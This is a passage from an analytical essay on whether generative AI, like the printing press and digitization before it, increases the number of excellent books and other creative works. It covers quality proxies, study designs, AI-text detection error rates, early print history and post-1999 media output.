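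The average and every percentile fall in three of the four cases. The 300th-best work shows whether volume grew enough to make up for lower quality, but it does not reveal displacement. In the earlier example, a flood of 2,000 works with a mean one standard deviation lower improves the 10th-best work by 0.03 standard deviations and the 300th-best by 0.24. If the flood also drives out the makers of a fifth of the works in the old top tenth, the 300th-best work is still 0.2 better than before, but the 10th-best is 0.04 worse, and the number of works above the old top-1% bar falls from 10 to 8.9. The 0.07 difference between these two results for the 10th-best work would be very hard to detect. Noticing that particular successful authors have stopped publishing is easier, so a study also needs creators' histories.

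Researchers also need to know how many works were published. Official counts can miss a large increase because many people who self-publish e-books on Amazon neither register copyright nor use an ISBN, the standard book number that publishers buy. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that US copyright registrations for literary works were about the same in 2024 as in 2020, and that the number of new ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. But Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, cite a 38.7% increase in self-published titles with ISBNs in 2025.

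### Stand-ins for quality

Nobody can observe quality directly, so every study uses a substitute.

| Stand-in | When it becomes available | Does it cover obscure works? | Can it hold the bar fixed across years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or number of ratings | within months | yes, but most score close to zero | only with an age correction |
| Star ratings | within months | only if somebody rated them | doubtful |
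| Expert judgement | whenever researchers pay for it | yes | yes, if experts rate all years together |
| Prizes and annual best-of lists | within about a year | no | no |
| Best-of lists that look back over many years | after several years | no | partly |
| Survival | after decades | rarely | partly |

Economists mostly measure quality by sales, or by the number of customer ratings where sellers keep sales secret. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, which would include a low price. To check that ratings track sales, they compared the number of ratings with e-book sales estimates from the company Bookstat for books released between 2017 and 2020. The correlation, with both on a logarithmic scale, was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months, when the number of ratings still accounted for only 36% of the variation in sales. The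 Bookstat data end in 2022 and include only books that reached the top few hundred thousand in daily sales, so the check leaves out the barely read AI books that researchers now want to measure.

Andrey Fradkin, an economist and co-host of Justified Posteriors, objects that platforms keep changing how they ask customers for ratings. If a slightly larger share of buyers leave a rating, books will seem to have improved. Reimers and Waldfogel's May 2026 revision therefore also uses Amazon's sales rank, which does not depend on anyone leaving a rating. But Amazon gives no rank to a book without recent sales, and about a fifth of the unranked books in their sample had ratings from earlier readers.

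Even perfect sales figures would measure popularity, which can differ from quality. Early readers attract later ones, so two equally good books can end up with very different sales. A film or a fashion can raise demand for a whole category. Because readers have limited time, if twice as many equally good novels compete for the same readers, each gets about half as many ratings. A researcher who treats the number of ratings as a measure of quality will then wrongly conclude that the average novel got worse. One safeguard is to check whether human-written books still collect as many ratings as they used to.

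Star ratings avoid the problem of limited time but barely distinguish good books from ordinary ones. In the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel, the 100 most-rated books in a category and month averaged 4.49 stars, compared with 4.44 for all rated books. People mostly read books they expect to like, and they judge a thriller against other thrillers.

Experts can judge a book that nobody has bought and compare old and new work side by side, but they are expensive and they disagree. Prizes also draw on expert judgement, but juries have to pick a winner. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, argue from examples in film, literature and music that winners are often no better than the other nominees. They suggest that juries choose, say, five candidates and reward them equally. The first Nobel Prize in Literature, in 1901, went to the French poet Sully Prudhomme,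 an early example of what The Penn Gazette calls the questionable choices of major awards. Survival, meaning that people still read or play a work decades later, filters out much of the hype. But it also depends on which books schools teach and publishers reprint, and nobody will be able to use it to judge the novels of 2025 for decades.

### Why charts and prizes cannot count excellent works

Charts and prizes with a fixed number of places don't measure how much excellent work is produced. A chart with 100 places has 100 entries every week, however good the music is. If the number of excellent novels in a year rose from ten to a hundred, the Booker Prize jury would still choose one winner. Such lists can show who fills the places. Chakrabarty and colleagues rank the novels in their sample by Amazon sales rank for each genre and week, keep the top 25, and measure the proportion that contain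 substantial AI text. That proportion could rise because AI-made novels improved, because there were more of them, or because good human authors left, and the list would have 25 titles in every case.

Comparing works by release year avoids part of this problem. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, studied recorded music after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, using critics' rankings that cover many years, such as best-of-the-decade lists. Such a list has a fixed total but no quota for each year. If critics choose 100 albums from a decade and take 16 from 2008 and six from 2001, they evidently think 2008 was the better year for excellent albums. Waldfogel also used sales and airplay, reasoning that people should keep buying and playing music from a better year more, after allowing for the usual decline with age.

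Retrospective lists compare years but don't give the number of excellent works in any year. They leave out everything below the top, so they can't be used to measure average quality. Critics also need time to find the good works, especially when far more works come out.

### Correcting for age

A novel from 2020 has had longer to collect sales and ratings than one from 2025. To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded each book's number of ratings on 6 February 2026 and again on 5 April. They used the growth between those dates to calculate a daily growth rate for books of each age, then chained the rates together to estimate how many ratings each book would have 72 months after release. They assigned each unrated book a small expected number of ratings, based on how often unrated books of its age gained their first ratings and how many they gained.

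This correction assumes that a book from 2025 will gain readers at the same pace as older books did in early 2026. If AI-made books sell briefly and then disappear, the correction makes them look better than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid the projection by counting only advance orders and sales in the first 90 days after release. This treats books from every year alike, but it misses works that find their audience slowly, as Crawford's newsletter did.

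### Research designs and what threatens them

The simplest design compares works released before and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The comparison is more convincing if quality was steady for years and then changed abruptly, so Reimers and Waldfogel track it month by month from 2020. But as they acknowledge in the January version of their paper, this comparison has no control group. Anything else that changed after 2022, such as Amazon's recommendation system, would look like an effect of AI. A listener to Justified Posteriors suggested another problem, which is that authors may have used AI to finish books they would have published later anyway. Releases would then jump and fall back, but the number of excellent books over a decade would stay the same.

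Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group more exposed to AI with the change over the same period in a less exposed group, which serves as the control. Suppose travel books fall from an average of 100 ratings to 60, while law books fall from 100 to 90. Whatever else happened to reading presumably affected both, so researchers attribute the extra fall of 30 to AI. Correcting for age also matters less, because the books in both groups are equally old.

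Comparing categories with high and low exposure to AI works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel treat the categories where the number of releases grew fastest as highly exposed, but Fradkin objects that demand can cause that growth. A craze for running would bring both new readers and new authors to sports books, and the resulting rise in ratings would look like a benefit of AI. Researchers could instead determine each category's exposure in advance, for example by testing how well a language model imitates the genre. Even then, the comparison cannot detect an effect that is the same in every category.

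Researchers can also match creators who adopted AI with similar creators who did not, or compare books by the same author. This helps separate two explanations for weak AI books: weak authors are more likely to use AI, and AI makes a given author's books worse. But authors choose when to adopt AI. An author whose sales are already falling may turn to it, and the later books would do worse even if AI made no difference.

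A study that dropped authors who tried AI only once would greatly overstate its effect on output. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, 287 of the 385 authors who released further books with substantial AI text after their first one increased their output, but only 311 of all 824 adopters did. A study that tracked names would also miscount authors who use several pen names. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a romance author who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in a year, and such a study would record 21 productive newcomers.

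To test for displacement, Reimers and Waldfogel follow authors who debuted before 2023 and allow for how output usually changes over a career. Some of those authors now use AI, so the group's total output could rise even while authors who write without it give up. Counting only books without AI text can overstate displacement, because an author who switches to AI looks like one who stopped. A good test would follow individual authors, recording who switched, who slowed down, who stopped and how good their earlier work was.

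### Detecting AI text

All of these designs are stronger if researchers know which works AI helped to make. A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text, and the researcher chooses the threshold score above which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that a lower threshold catches more AI text but wrongly flags more human writing (false positives), while a higher one misses more AI text (false negatives). They expect detectors' accuracy to keep changing as AI models and the tools for disguising AI text develop.

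The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. AI imitations of a particular author are harder to catch. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations overall, but only 1% to 5% of the fiction imitations. Originality.ai, the weakest of the three, also flagged 10% of the human fiction as AI.

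False positives matter most where AI is rare, as it may be among the best books. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI books and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 1% of bestselling novels, about half of the bestsellers the detector flags are human. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the total. If the same detector flags 30% of a set of books, the true AI share is (30 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 33%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply a more elaborate correction to five million web pages. They estimate false positives from pages captured before 2022, when hardly any contained AI text, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

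Better detectors cannot settle whether a partly AI-made work should count as AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither flagged any of the originals. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero classed 108 of them as human. The measured share of AI works therefore depends on the detector and on how much AI editing counts.

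Reimers and Waldfogel run Pangram on a 1,000-word preview of each book, so they miss AI-written chapters that follow a human-written opening. Chakrabarty and colleagues scan whole novels, but a single flagged passage removes a novel from their "no AI text" group. Pangram's reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applies to each passage independently, about 8% of entirely human-written novels with 200 passages would be wrongly excluded from that group. Both studies examine prose, so a novel that a person writes from a plot invented by ChatGPT counts as fully human.

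### A test that would separate the cases

No existing data source can fill in the whole table of predictions, but researchers could collect the missing information. They would count the releases of one kind of work, such as romance novels, from 2019 to 2021 and from 2024 to 2026. They would then draw random samples from both periods, without regard to sales, and ask experts to rate every work on one scale. The experts would see the works in mixed order, without names, covers, dates or sales figures. A later work could count as excellent if it scored above the threshold for the best 1% of the earlier works. Multiplying the share of later works that qualify by the number of later releases gives the number of excellent later works.

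The samples have to be large because excellent works are rare. In the flood described earlier, only 0.36% of works are excellent, so a random sample of 5,000 new works would include about 18, give or take four. That margin is too wide to tell a 9% rise in the number of excellent works from an 11% fall. Researchers could sample more heavily where excellent works are likely, for instance among authors with a strong record, and then weight the results to represent the whole market, as Visokay and colleagues do to cover the rare, heavily linked websites. Researchers would still have to read many books that nobody bought, because the printing-press argument depends on talent that earlier gatekeepers overlooked.

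AI judges would cost less, but they would not be blind to who wrote each work. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name, from the text alone, the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well. Human judges may also guess that AI wrote a work, so researchers should ask for their guesses at the end and check whether these affected the scores. Several judges should score each work, and new judges should score the top works again, since some will have scored well by luck.

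Researchers would also trace the earlier works' writers under all their pen names and record whether those who wrote the excellent ones still publish and whether they use AI. If the number of excellent works fell and many of these writers had stopped publishing, displacement would be the likely cause. If they were publishing as much as before but their work scored lower, the cause would be a decline in quality.

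The judges should also rate a sample from 2016 to 2018. If scores drift between that period and 2019 to 2021, when AI played almost no part, the researchers will know how much change to expect from shifting tastes alone. Short stories would be the quickest place to start, because a judge can read dozens in the time one novel takes.

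## The printing press, 1450 to 1800

Nobody can run that test on the age of print, because much of what the early printers made no longer exists. Historians can estimate how many books were published and what they cost, and many readers of the time wrote down their opinions of the growing number of books. The printing-press argument depends on the quality of new writing, for which there is much less evidence.

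### Copies, editions and prices

Most accounts of the growth in output rely on *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009), by the economic historians Buringh and Van Zanden, which estimates how many books Western Europe produced in each century. The table takes their figures from *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, a chart by the Wikipedia contributor Tentotwo (2011). The totals exclude printed works of fewer than 50 pages, such as pamphlets and single sheets.

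| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 million | none |
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | very few | 217 million |
| 17th | very few | 532 million |
| 18th | very few | 984 million |

Manuscript output rose by about 80% between the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, before print took over. AI Impacts calculates in *Historic trends in book production* that book output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

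Both columns are uncertain. For manuscripts, Buringh and Van Zanden scaled up a sample of surviving manuscripts with so many correction factors that AI Impacts considers the result very fragile. For printed books, they counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They regard the totals as lower bounds because they did not account for lost editions. Other scholars assume different print runs. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* cites one scholar's average of 200 copies for the whole fifteenth century, and also norms of 350 copies in the 1470s and 500 in the 1480s. With 30,000 editions, an average of 200 copies gives 6 million books and an average of 500 gives 15 million. Even the higher total is far below the more than 200 million estimated for the next century.

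These are numbers of copies, but the printing-press argument is about the number of works. Catalogues of editions come closer to measuring that. The British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue*, which covers nearly everything printed with movable type before 1501, listed 30,518 editions in August 2016, though a few actually date from the sixteenth century. The Universal Short Title Catalogue opened to the public in 2011 with 362,000 records for 1450 to 1600, according to the University of St Andrews' *The Universal Short Title Catalogue* (2021). By October 2025 it had more than 1.65 million editions up to 1700, according to the university's *Celebrating 30 years of USTC* (2025). The British Library's count and the 2011 records together imply that printers issued about eleven times as many editions in the sixteenth century as in the second half of the fifteenth, or between five and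 six times as many a year.

Even the number of editions overstates the number of new works. In Buringh and Van Zanden's data, every new edition of the Bible counts as a new title, though an exact reprint does not (the definitions are in Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*). Ambrogio Calepino's dictionary, first published in 1503, had gone through 150 editions by 1785. Transport was so expensive that when readers in Strasbourg wanted a book from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually print a new edition, which added no new work. Nobody has a good figure for how fast the number of new works grew, but it must have grown more slowly than the number of editions.

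Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years after Gutenberg, enough to bring a book down to about 9% of its original price in a century. Part of that drop came from plainer books. Prices for books of similar content and format fell by 1.7% a year, which leaves about 18% of the original price after a century. Competition also lowered prices, which fell by 25% in a city when one more printing firm set up there. The comparison with the manuscript age is less certain. For England, the economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 book prices from before 1450, too few to show how far books had already become cheaper as paper replaced parchment.

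### What the early presses issued

Gutenberg's first book was probably a Latin school grammar of about 28 pages by the fourth-century author Aelius Donatus. Only fragments survive, because nobody thought it worth keeping, according to a LISNews summary of an interview with Andrew Pettegree, the historian who wrote *The Book in the Renaissance* (2010). Pettegree thinks Gutenberg would have done better to stick to grammars.

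Large books were financially risky because the printer had to buy all the paper long before the first copy sold. Printers therefore needed small commissions from the start, according to Fine Books Magazine's *Renaissance Readers*, an account of Pettegree's book. They printed calendars, almanacs, official notices and indulgences, the certificates that the Church issued to people who had paid to shorten their time in purgatory. Around 1498, one monastery ordered 200,000 certificates with a blank space for the sinner's name, as many items as 400 editions of 500 copies each (Ramdas, *Press for profit*). Danny Reviews' *The Book in the Renaissance* reports Pettegree's view that many publishers, perhaps most, made their money from such jobs rather than from books.

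The first printed books were mostly old or religious. By Dittmar's count, 72% of books printed from 1450 to 1500 were in Latin. His later analysis of English titles found that almost all of those from the late 1400s were on religious topics, according to Our World in Data. Medical publishers concentrated on ancient authors, above all the Greek physician Galen. Because the press mostly reproduced existing texts in its first fifty years, this period provides little evidence about whether cheap copies lead to excellent new texts.

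New kinds of writing appeared, often humble ones. Printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550, including arithmetic books that taught apprentices to calculate interest and convert currencies. Qiyi Zhao, an economist at Stanford, argues in *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450–1550* that this mattered more than making medieval books cheaper. A scribe copied one book for one customer, while a printer had to find hundreds of buyers, and more of these were to be found among poorer and less educated people. Printers therefore produced shorter and simpler books, and a wider variety of them to avoid competing directly. By 1550 the average book had arguably become slighter, but merchants' apprentices now had books written for them, which they had lacked before.

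### Complaints about the flood

The first critics objected to the quality of the printing. According to Pettegree, quoted in The New Atlantis, early editions were often smudged and full of mistakes, and fell short of the best Italian manuscripts. In 1471 the humanist Niccolò Perotti, angry about errors in a Roman edition of Pliny, proposed that the pope appoint a scholar to check texts before they were printed. Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe in Venice, wrote in the 1470s that the pen was a virgin and the press a whore. He had lost work to printers, and complained that they corrupted the young with cheap, indecent books.

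Later writers worried more about quantity. Erasmus, one of the best-selling authors in Europe, attacked printers for filling the world with new books in the essay on "make haste slowly" in his *Adages*. He held that a glut harms scholarship even when the books are good. In 1545 the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings and scholars to do something about it. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes the French scholar Adrien Baillet, who feared in 1685 that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. The philosopher Leibniz, who also worked as a librarian, wrote of "that horrible mass of books which keeps on growing" (quoted in the American Libraries notice of Blair's later book).

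These complaints don't measure how well people were writing. Misprints are a fault in copying, and Gessner and Leibniz were objecting to the volume of books, which would have troubled them even if every book had been excellent. Scholars had also complained of too many books long before the press. Seneca mocked people who owned more books than they could read, and in 1255 the Dominican Vincent of Beauvais gave the multitude of books and the shortness of time as his reasons for compiling an encyclopedia. In *Too Much to Know*, Blair (2011) argues from such cases that the feeling of overload is ancient and that print spread it to far more people. She also notes that printing existed in China for centuries without anyone blaming it for an excess of books (cited in Alexander, *Undents, volvelles, and Didymus the Brazen-Gutted*). Some contemporaries were delighted by the press. In 1474 the German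 monk Werner Rolewinck praised it for opening to everyone a treasure house of wisdom that only a few students in the great university towns could have consulted (quoted in VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*).

### Grub Street and the novel

In Britain, the cheap print trade relied on chapbooks, small unbound booklets that pedlars carried from village to village, and on ballads, each printed on a single sheet. Scientific American describes how people pinned the ballads to alehouse walls and sang them to neighbours who could not read. The ballads reached places that expensive books seldom did.

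London's market for hired writing grew after 1695, when Parliament allowed the law requiring printers to have a licence for each book to lapse. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 described the residents of Grub Street, a real street near Moorfields, as "writers of small histories, dictionaries, and temporary poems", and he was including himself. Their critics did not reliably pick out the bad writers. Alexander Pope, an excellent judge of verse, mocked both Daniel Defoe and Eliza Haywood as hacks in his satire *The Dunciad* (1728). Readers have since disagreed with him about Defoe, who had spent decades writing pamphlets and journalism before *Robinson Crusoe* came out in 1719, when he was nearly sixty.

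Novels followed the same pattern later in the century. Few titles in the English Short Title Catalogue from the 1600s count as fiction, and the number rose markedly in the 1700s. James Raven's bibliography of English novels lists 1,421 new ones for 1770 to 1799, and its companion volume lists 2,256 for the next thirty years. Reviewers tired of them, and commercial lending libraries, which bought novels in bulk, got much of the blame. In *Northanger Abbey*, which Jane Austen drafted in the late 1790s, the narrator teases reviewers for complaining about "the trash with which the press now groans". Austen had read a great many of these novels, learned the conventions of Gothic fiction from them, and wrote a better book by parodying those conventions.

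The optimists' historical case is strongest here. Great novels came out of the same shops as the trash and often borrowed its plots. But these novels, like Béchard's examples, are only the successes. A smaller, more selective book trade might have refused Defoe and produced fewer great novels, or it might have produced about as many, because some of these authors would have written anyway.

### How readers learned to sort

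Readers coped partly by varying how closely they read. Francis Bacon advised them in 1612 to taste some books, swallow others and digest only a few. Scholars also bought more books. Blair reports that a typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century owned about sixty. A century later Montaigne had about a thousand, an exceptional number, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand.

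Owners of that many books needed ways to find things in them. Alphabetical indexes go back to the thirteenth century, but printers made them a selling point, advertising complete and corrected indexes on title pages, occasionally in books that had no index. Readers compiled their own where the printer's was poor. Gessner responded to the abundance he complained about by trying to list all known books in his *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545). He also published instructions for making an index quickly by writing each entry on a slip of paper, sorting the slips and pasting them down. Baillet responded to his fear of barbarism with a multi-volume guide to what the learned had thought of various authors.

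These remedies themselves added to the amount of print. Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum humanae vitae*, a collection of examples of human conduct, began in 1565 at 1,400 large pages and had grown fivefold by 1604. The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel complained that such reference works mangled quotations and cost too much (70 florins for one from 1631). By 1722 a French writer was blaming summaries, indexes and dictionaries for weakening the zeal that had once made people learned, a complaint similar to Farrell's suspicion that AI users will skip the work that would have taught them.

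Book reviews first appeared in the late seventeenth century, more than two hundred years after Gutenberg, according to James Delbourgo's 2011 review of Blair's *Too Much to Know*. By the eighteenth century, reviewing had become an industry. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller claimed to have written 9,000 reviews in 31 years, or about 290 a year.

Buyers could judge books more quickly by the publisher's name. The Venetian printer Aldus Manutius marked his accurate editions of the classics with a dolphin and anchor, and buyers trusted the mark enough that printers in Lyon counterfeited his books. In 1503 Aldus published a list of misprints to help customers recognise the fakes, but the counterfeiters could use the same list to correct them. His mark was an early attempt by a seller to escape the lemons problem. His reputation helped him because he had to invest in type, paper and editors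 to earn it. A mark did not help an unknown author whose printer was also unknown.

### Can anyone count the excellent works?

Any count of all the works printed is too low, because many have vanished, and the losses are uneven.

Bibliographers can infer that editions were lost from the copies that remain. *The Shape of Incunable Survival* (Green, 2011) compares each copy's survival to a coin toss. If each copy had even a 3% chance of surviving, most fifteenth-century editions should now exist in about 7 to 18 copies. But about 30% of the known editions from before 1601 survive in a single copy, so many more must have left none. Paul Needham, who worked on the study with Green and the economist Frank McIntyre, had earlier given two examples. The 1492 Basel edition of St Ambrose's works survives in more than 150 copies, so it is unlikely that another edition from those years disappeared completely.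 The chivalric romance *Paris et Vienne* survives in six fifteenth-century editions, five of them in one copy each and the sixth in two, so other editions of it were probably lost.

Statisticians call the problem of estimating how many early books have been lost the unseen species problem, because ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *Bibliographic databases and early printing* (2014) credits Ernst Consentius with applying the idea to early books in 1932, before ecologists had named it. Green and McIntyre estimate that about 60% of broadsides (single sheets), as much as 30% of quartos (medium-sized books) and 15% of folios (the largest) have disappeared, according to Linguistic DNA's *Lost Books*.

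Broadsides survived less often than folios, so surviving works give a distorted picture of what the presses made. Suppose a library catalogue lists 100 of each. At Green and McIntyre's rates, printers issued about 250 broadsides and 118 folios, so broadsides were 68% of the original output, compared with 50% of the catalogue. Libraries kept large Latin books and threw away, or never bought, the almanacs. The surviving record therefore makes both the average quality and the share of excellent works look higher than they were.

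Counting the excellent works is harder still, because the usual measure is whether people still read them. In "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000), the literary historian Franco Moretti estimated that a canon of two hundred nineteenth-century British novels, which he considered generous, would be about 0.5% of the novels published. That implies some 40,000 novels, nearly all of them now unread. The 0.5% is not a reliable estimate of the share that were excellent, because teachers and publishers can keep only so many old novels in circulation, whatever the quality of the rest. If Victorian writers had produced twice as many excellent novels, the canon would probably not be twice as long.

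Moretti's explanation of why most books are forgotten is another reason to doubt that reading. He argued that readers decide within a generation or so which books survive, and that they tend to choose what others are already reading, so a small early lead can become permanent. To see whether the survivors had anything the others lacked, he compared Conan Doyle's detective stories with those of forgotten rivals. Many of the rivals used no clues, or used clues that played no part in solving the crime. Conan Doyle used them more consistently, though he often withheld what a reader would need to solve the case. This suggests that survival reflects quality to some extent, at least for one device in one genre, but it does not show how many good stories were also forgotten.

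Comparing the print centuries with the manuscript centuries is also difficult because print itself improved a work's chances of survival. Hyperallergic's *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says* reports an estimate, made with the unseen species method, that nearly a third of medieval tales and over 90% of the manuscripts are gone. Suppose ten excellent tales survive from one medieval century and twenty excellent works from a later, printed one. If a third of the medieval ones disappeared and none of the printed ones did, the true figures are fifteen and twenty, so the number rose by a third rather than doubling. This correction is probably too strong, since people made more copies of the tales they loved, but some correction is needed. Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 contains eighteen plays that had never appeared in print, including *Macbeth* and *The Tempest*, and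 without it they might well have been lost.

Researchers could still attempt a version of the blind test on eighteenth-century novels, because libraries have digitised many of the obscure ones. Comparing novels from the 1770s with novels from the 1790s would show whether quality changed as output grew, but it would not isolate the effect of the press, which was already more than three hundred years old by 1770.

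### How far print resembles generative AI

The analogy's main weakness is that the press made copying cheaper, while generative AI makes composing cheaper. In 1483, the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a text. A scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Each printed copy cost about 1/340 as much as a handmade one, but the whole print run cost as much as three handmade copies.

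Suppose an author takes 200 days to write a book of 60,000 words. A scribe copying 3,000 words a day, the rate Clark gives, needs 20 days to copy it. If a printing costs as much as three handmade copies, it is equivalent to 60 days of copying. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a program cuts the writing time to two days.

| How the book is made | Days of work for 1 reader | Days of work for 100 readers |
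|---|---|---|
| Author writes, scribe copies | 220 | 2,200 |
| Author writes, press prints | 260 | 260 |
| Author writes, electronic copies | 200 | 200 |
| AI-assisted, electronic copies | 2 | 2 |

Printing a hundred copies of a book took almost 90% less work than copying them by hand, but printing a single copy took more. Print therefore favoured works that many people wanted, and a printer had to expect enough buyers before buying the paper. Generative AI removes the need for readers, because someone can make a book in an afternoon and lose only that time if nobody wants it.

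This difference partly supports the optimists. Crawford's argument is about the cost of an attempt, and AI reduces that cost far more than the press did, so it should produce many more attempts. But an author in 1550 put as much thought into a book as one in 1450, so it was reasonable to expect the extra books to be roughly as good as the old ones, allowing for less experienced writers. There is no reason to expect the same when a program does most of the writing.

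Print and generative AI also compete with different people. Print competed with scribes, who copied other people's words, and it gave authors a larger public. Dittmar and Seabold found that the median professor at an Italian university earned no more than a skilled worker before printing, and that professors' pay rose sharply after it spread. Pay rose most for teachers of subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, and universities offered more courses in them. Other things were changing in Renaissance Italy, and what happened to professors may not have happened to poets. Still, print was associated with higher pay for the people with the most to write, not with their displacement. Generative AI competes with authors directly, so its effect on their incomes could go the other way.

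The two periods also differ in readership. Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the rise in output after the mid-fifteenth century to lower prices and higher literacy, which reinforced each other because cheap books made learning to read more worthwhile. The population also grew, so over three centuries the extra books found extra readers. Amazon's monthly e-book releases tripled in about three years, but neither the number of readers nor their free time grew at anything like that rate. Machine translation may expand readership a little, for example by making a Finnish novel available to readers in Brazil. Mostly, though, new books now have to take readers from other books, which leads to income dilution.

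The history of the press does not support the idea that the generation that sees a surge in output also gets the benefit. The bibliography came about a century after the press, the review more than two centuries after, and the novel boom three centuries after. Tools for sorting AI output may come faster, since programmers can improve a recommendation system in weeks, but reputations and critical habits depend on people and may not develop any faster.

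### The reply that print made new authors

Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that print did more than copy, because cheap books changed who could write and how. Dittmar describes Thomas Platter, who wandered penniless across Europe and began formal schooling at eighteen. He worked as a rope maker to pay for his books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and eventually became a schoolmaster, professor and printer. He could hardly have owned those books at the old prices. The chapbook trade and Grub Street let other outsiders make a living by writing.

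Print also made compiling books much faster. Blair describes compilers who cut passages out of printed books, which had become cheap enough to destroy, and pasted them together. Gessner recommended buying two copies for the purpose. The Italian polymath Girolamo Cardano promised that scissors and paste could do in three days what might take a year of transcribing. William Smellie, who assembled most of the first *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, used to joke that he had made it with a pair of scissors. So early modern readers had books whose makers had not really written them, and some, like the *Britannica*, were worth having.

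The reply explains where many new authors came from, but they still had to learn to write, unlike someone who asks a program for a novel. The compilers are a closer parallel to people who use generative AI this way, and the compilers' best products were reference works, which depend more on gathering and arranging material than on originality.

It is hard to tell how many excellent authors the press added, because population, schooling and religious conflict were changing at the same time. The closest evidence to an experiment compares cities that had presses early with similar cities that did not. Dittmar found that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster in the following century. Printers might have chosen promising cities, so he also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to predict which cities got presses early for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Zhao has since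 argued that measures of this kind often produce falsely significant results. City growth also doesn't show whether a city produced more good writers.

*How the medium shapes the message* comes closer to the question. It also uses distance from Mainz, along with nearly 50,000 biographies of famous people, and finds that cities that adopted printing earlier were later more likely to be the birthplaces of famous scientists and artists. Zhao's objection applies here too. The paper's own interpretation also gives optimists less support, because a new medium changes whose names enter the historical record, so a painter or astronomer born near a press had a better chance of fame whether or not the work was any better.

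## Recorded music, films and books after digitization

Unlike historians of print, researchers who study music, films and books from the last few decades have sales figures, airplay logs and reviews of thousands of works. They can use these records to check whether cheaper production led to more excellent work, especially after 1999, when the internet made copying free and people could do much of a studio's work on home computers.

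### Sousa and the home studio

In 1906 the American bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa attacked the phonograph and the player piano in a magazine essay, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He predicted that children would stop practising once a machine could play for them, that amateur players would die out, and that the nation's taste would decline with them. He also complained that the companies selling records and piano rolls paid composers nothing. Congress addressed the complaint about pay in 1909 by giving composers two cents for each copy. The fear about practice has persisted, and Farrell's suspicion about AI users is a recent version of it. But Sousa's machines only reproduced performances, so people still had to compose and play the music.

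Cheap home recording came closer to changing how people make music. The Portastudio, which Teac released in 1979, recorded four separate tracks on an ordinary cassette, so one person could record a whole song at home. Record companies at the time worried more about copying than about quality, and in Britain they campaigned under the slogan "Home Taping Is Killing Music". Bruce Springsteen used a Portastudio to record the songs on *Nebraska* (1982). He meant the tapes as sketches for his band, but he preferred them to the band's versions and released them. *Nebraska* shows that a cheap machine can capture an excellent album. But Springsteen was already a star, and the printing-press argument depends on people who had not yet had access to a studio.

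### What became cheap after 1999

More people could release creative work once recording and distribution moved to computers. Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, cites an industry estimate that launching an album by a new artist in the traditional way cost about $1 million. Later, a musician could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and some software, and put the song on iTunes for about $10. Film-makers could buy a suitable digital camera for a few thousand dollars, roughly 1% of the price of the earlier equipment. Authors could upload a manuscript to Amazon without an agent, an editor or a publisher.

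Output grew in every medium.

| New works | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Songs listed in the MusicBrainz database | about 50,000 (1988) | almost 350,000 (2007) |
| Feature films made in the US | about 1,200 (2000) | nearly 3,000 (2010) |
| Self-published books | about 85,000 (2008) | almost 400,000 (2012) |
| New US television series | about 100 (2000) | more than 250 (mid-2010s) |

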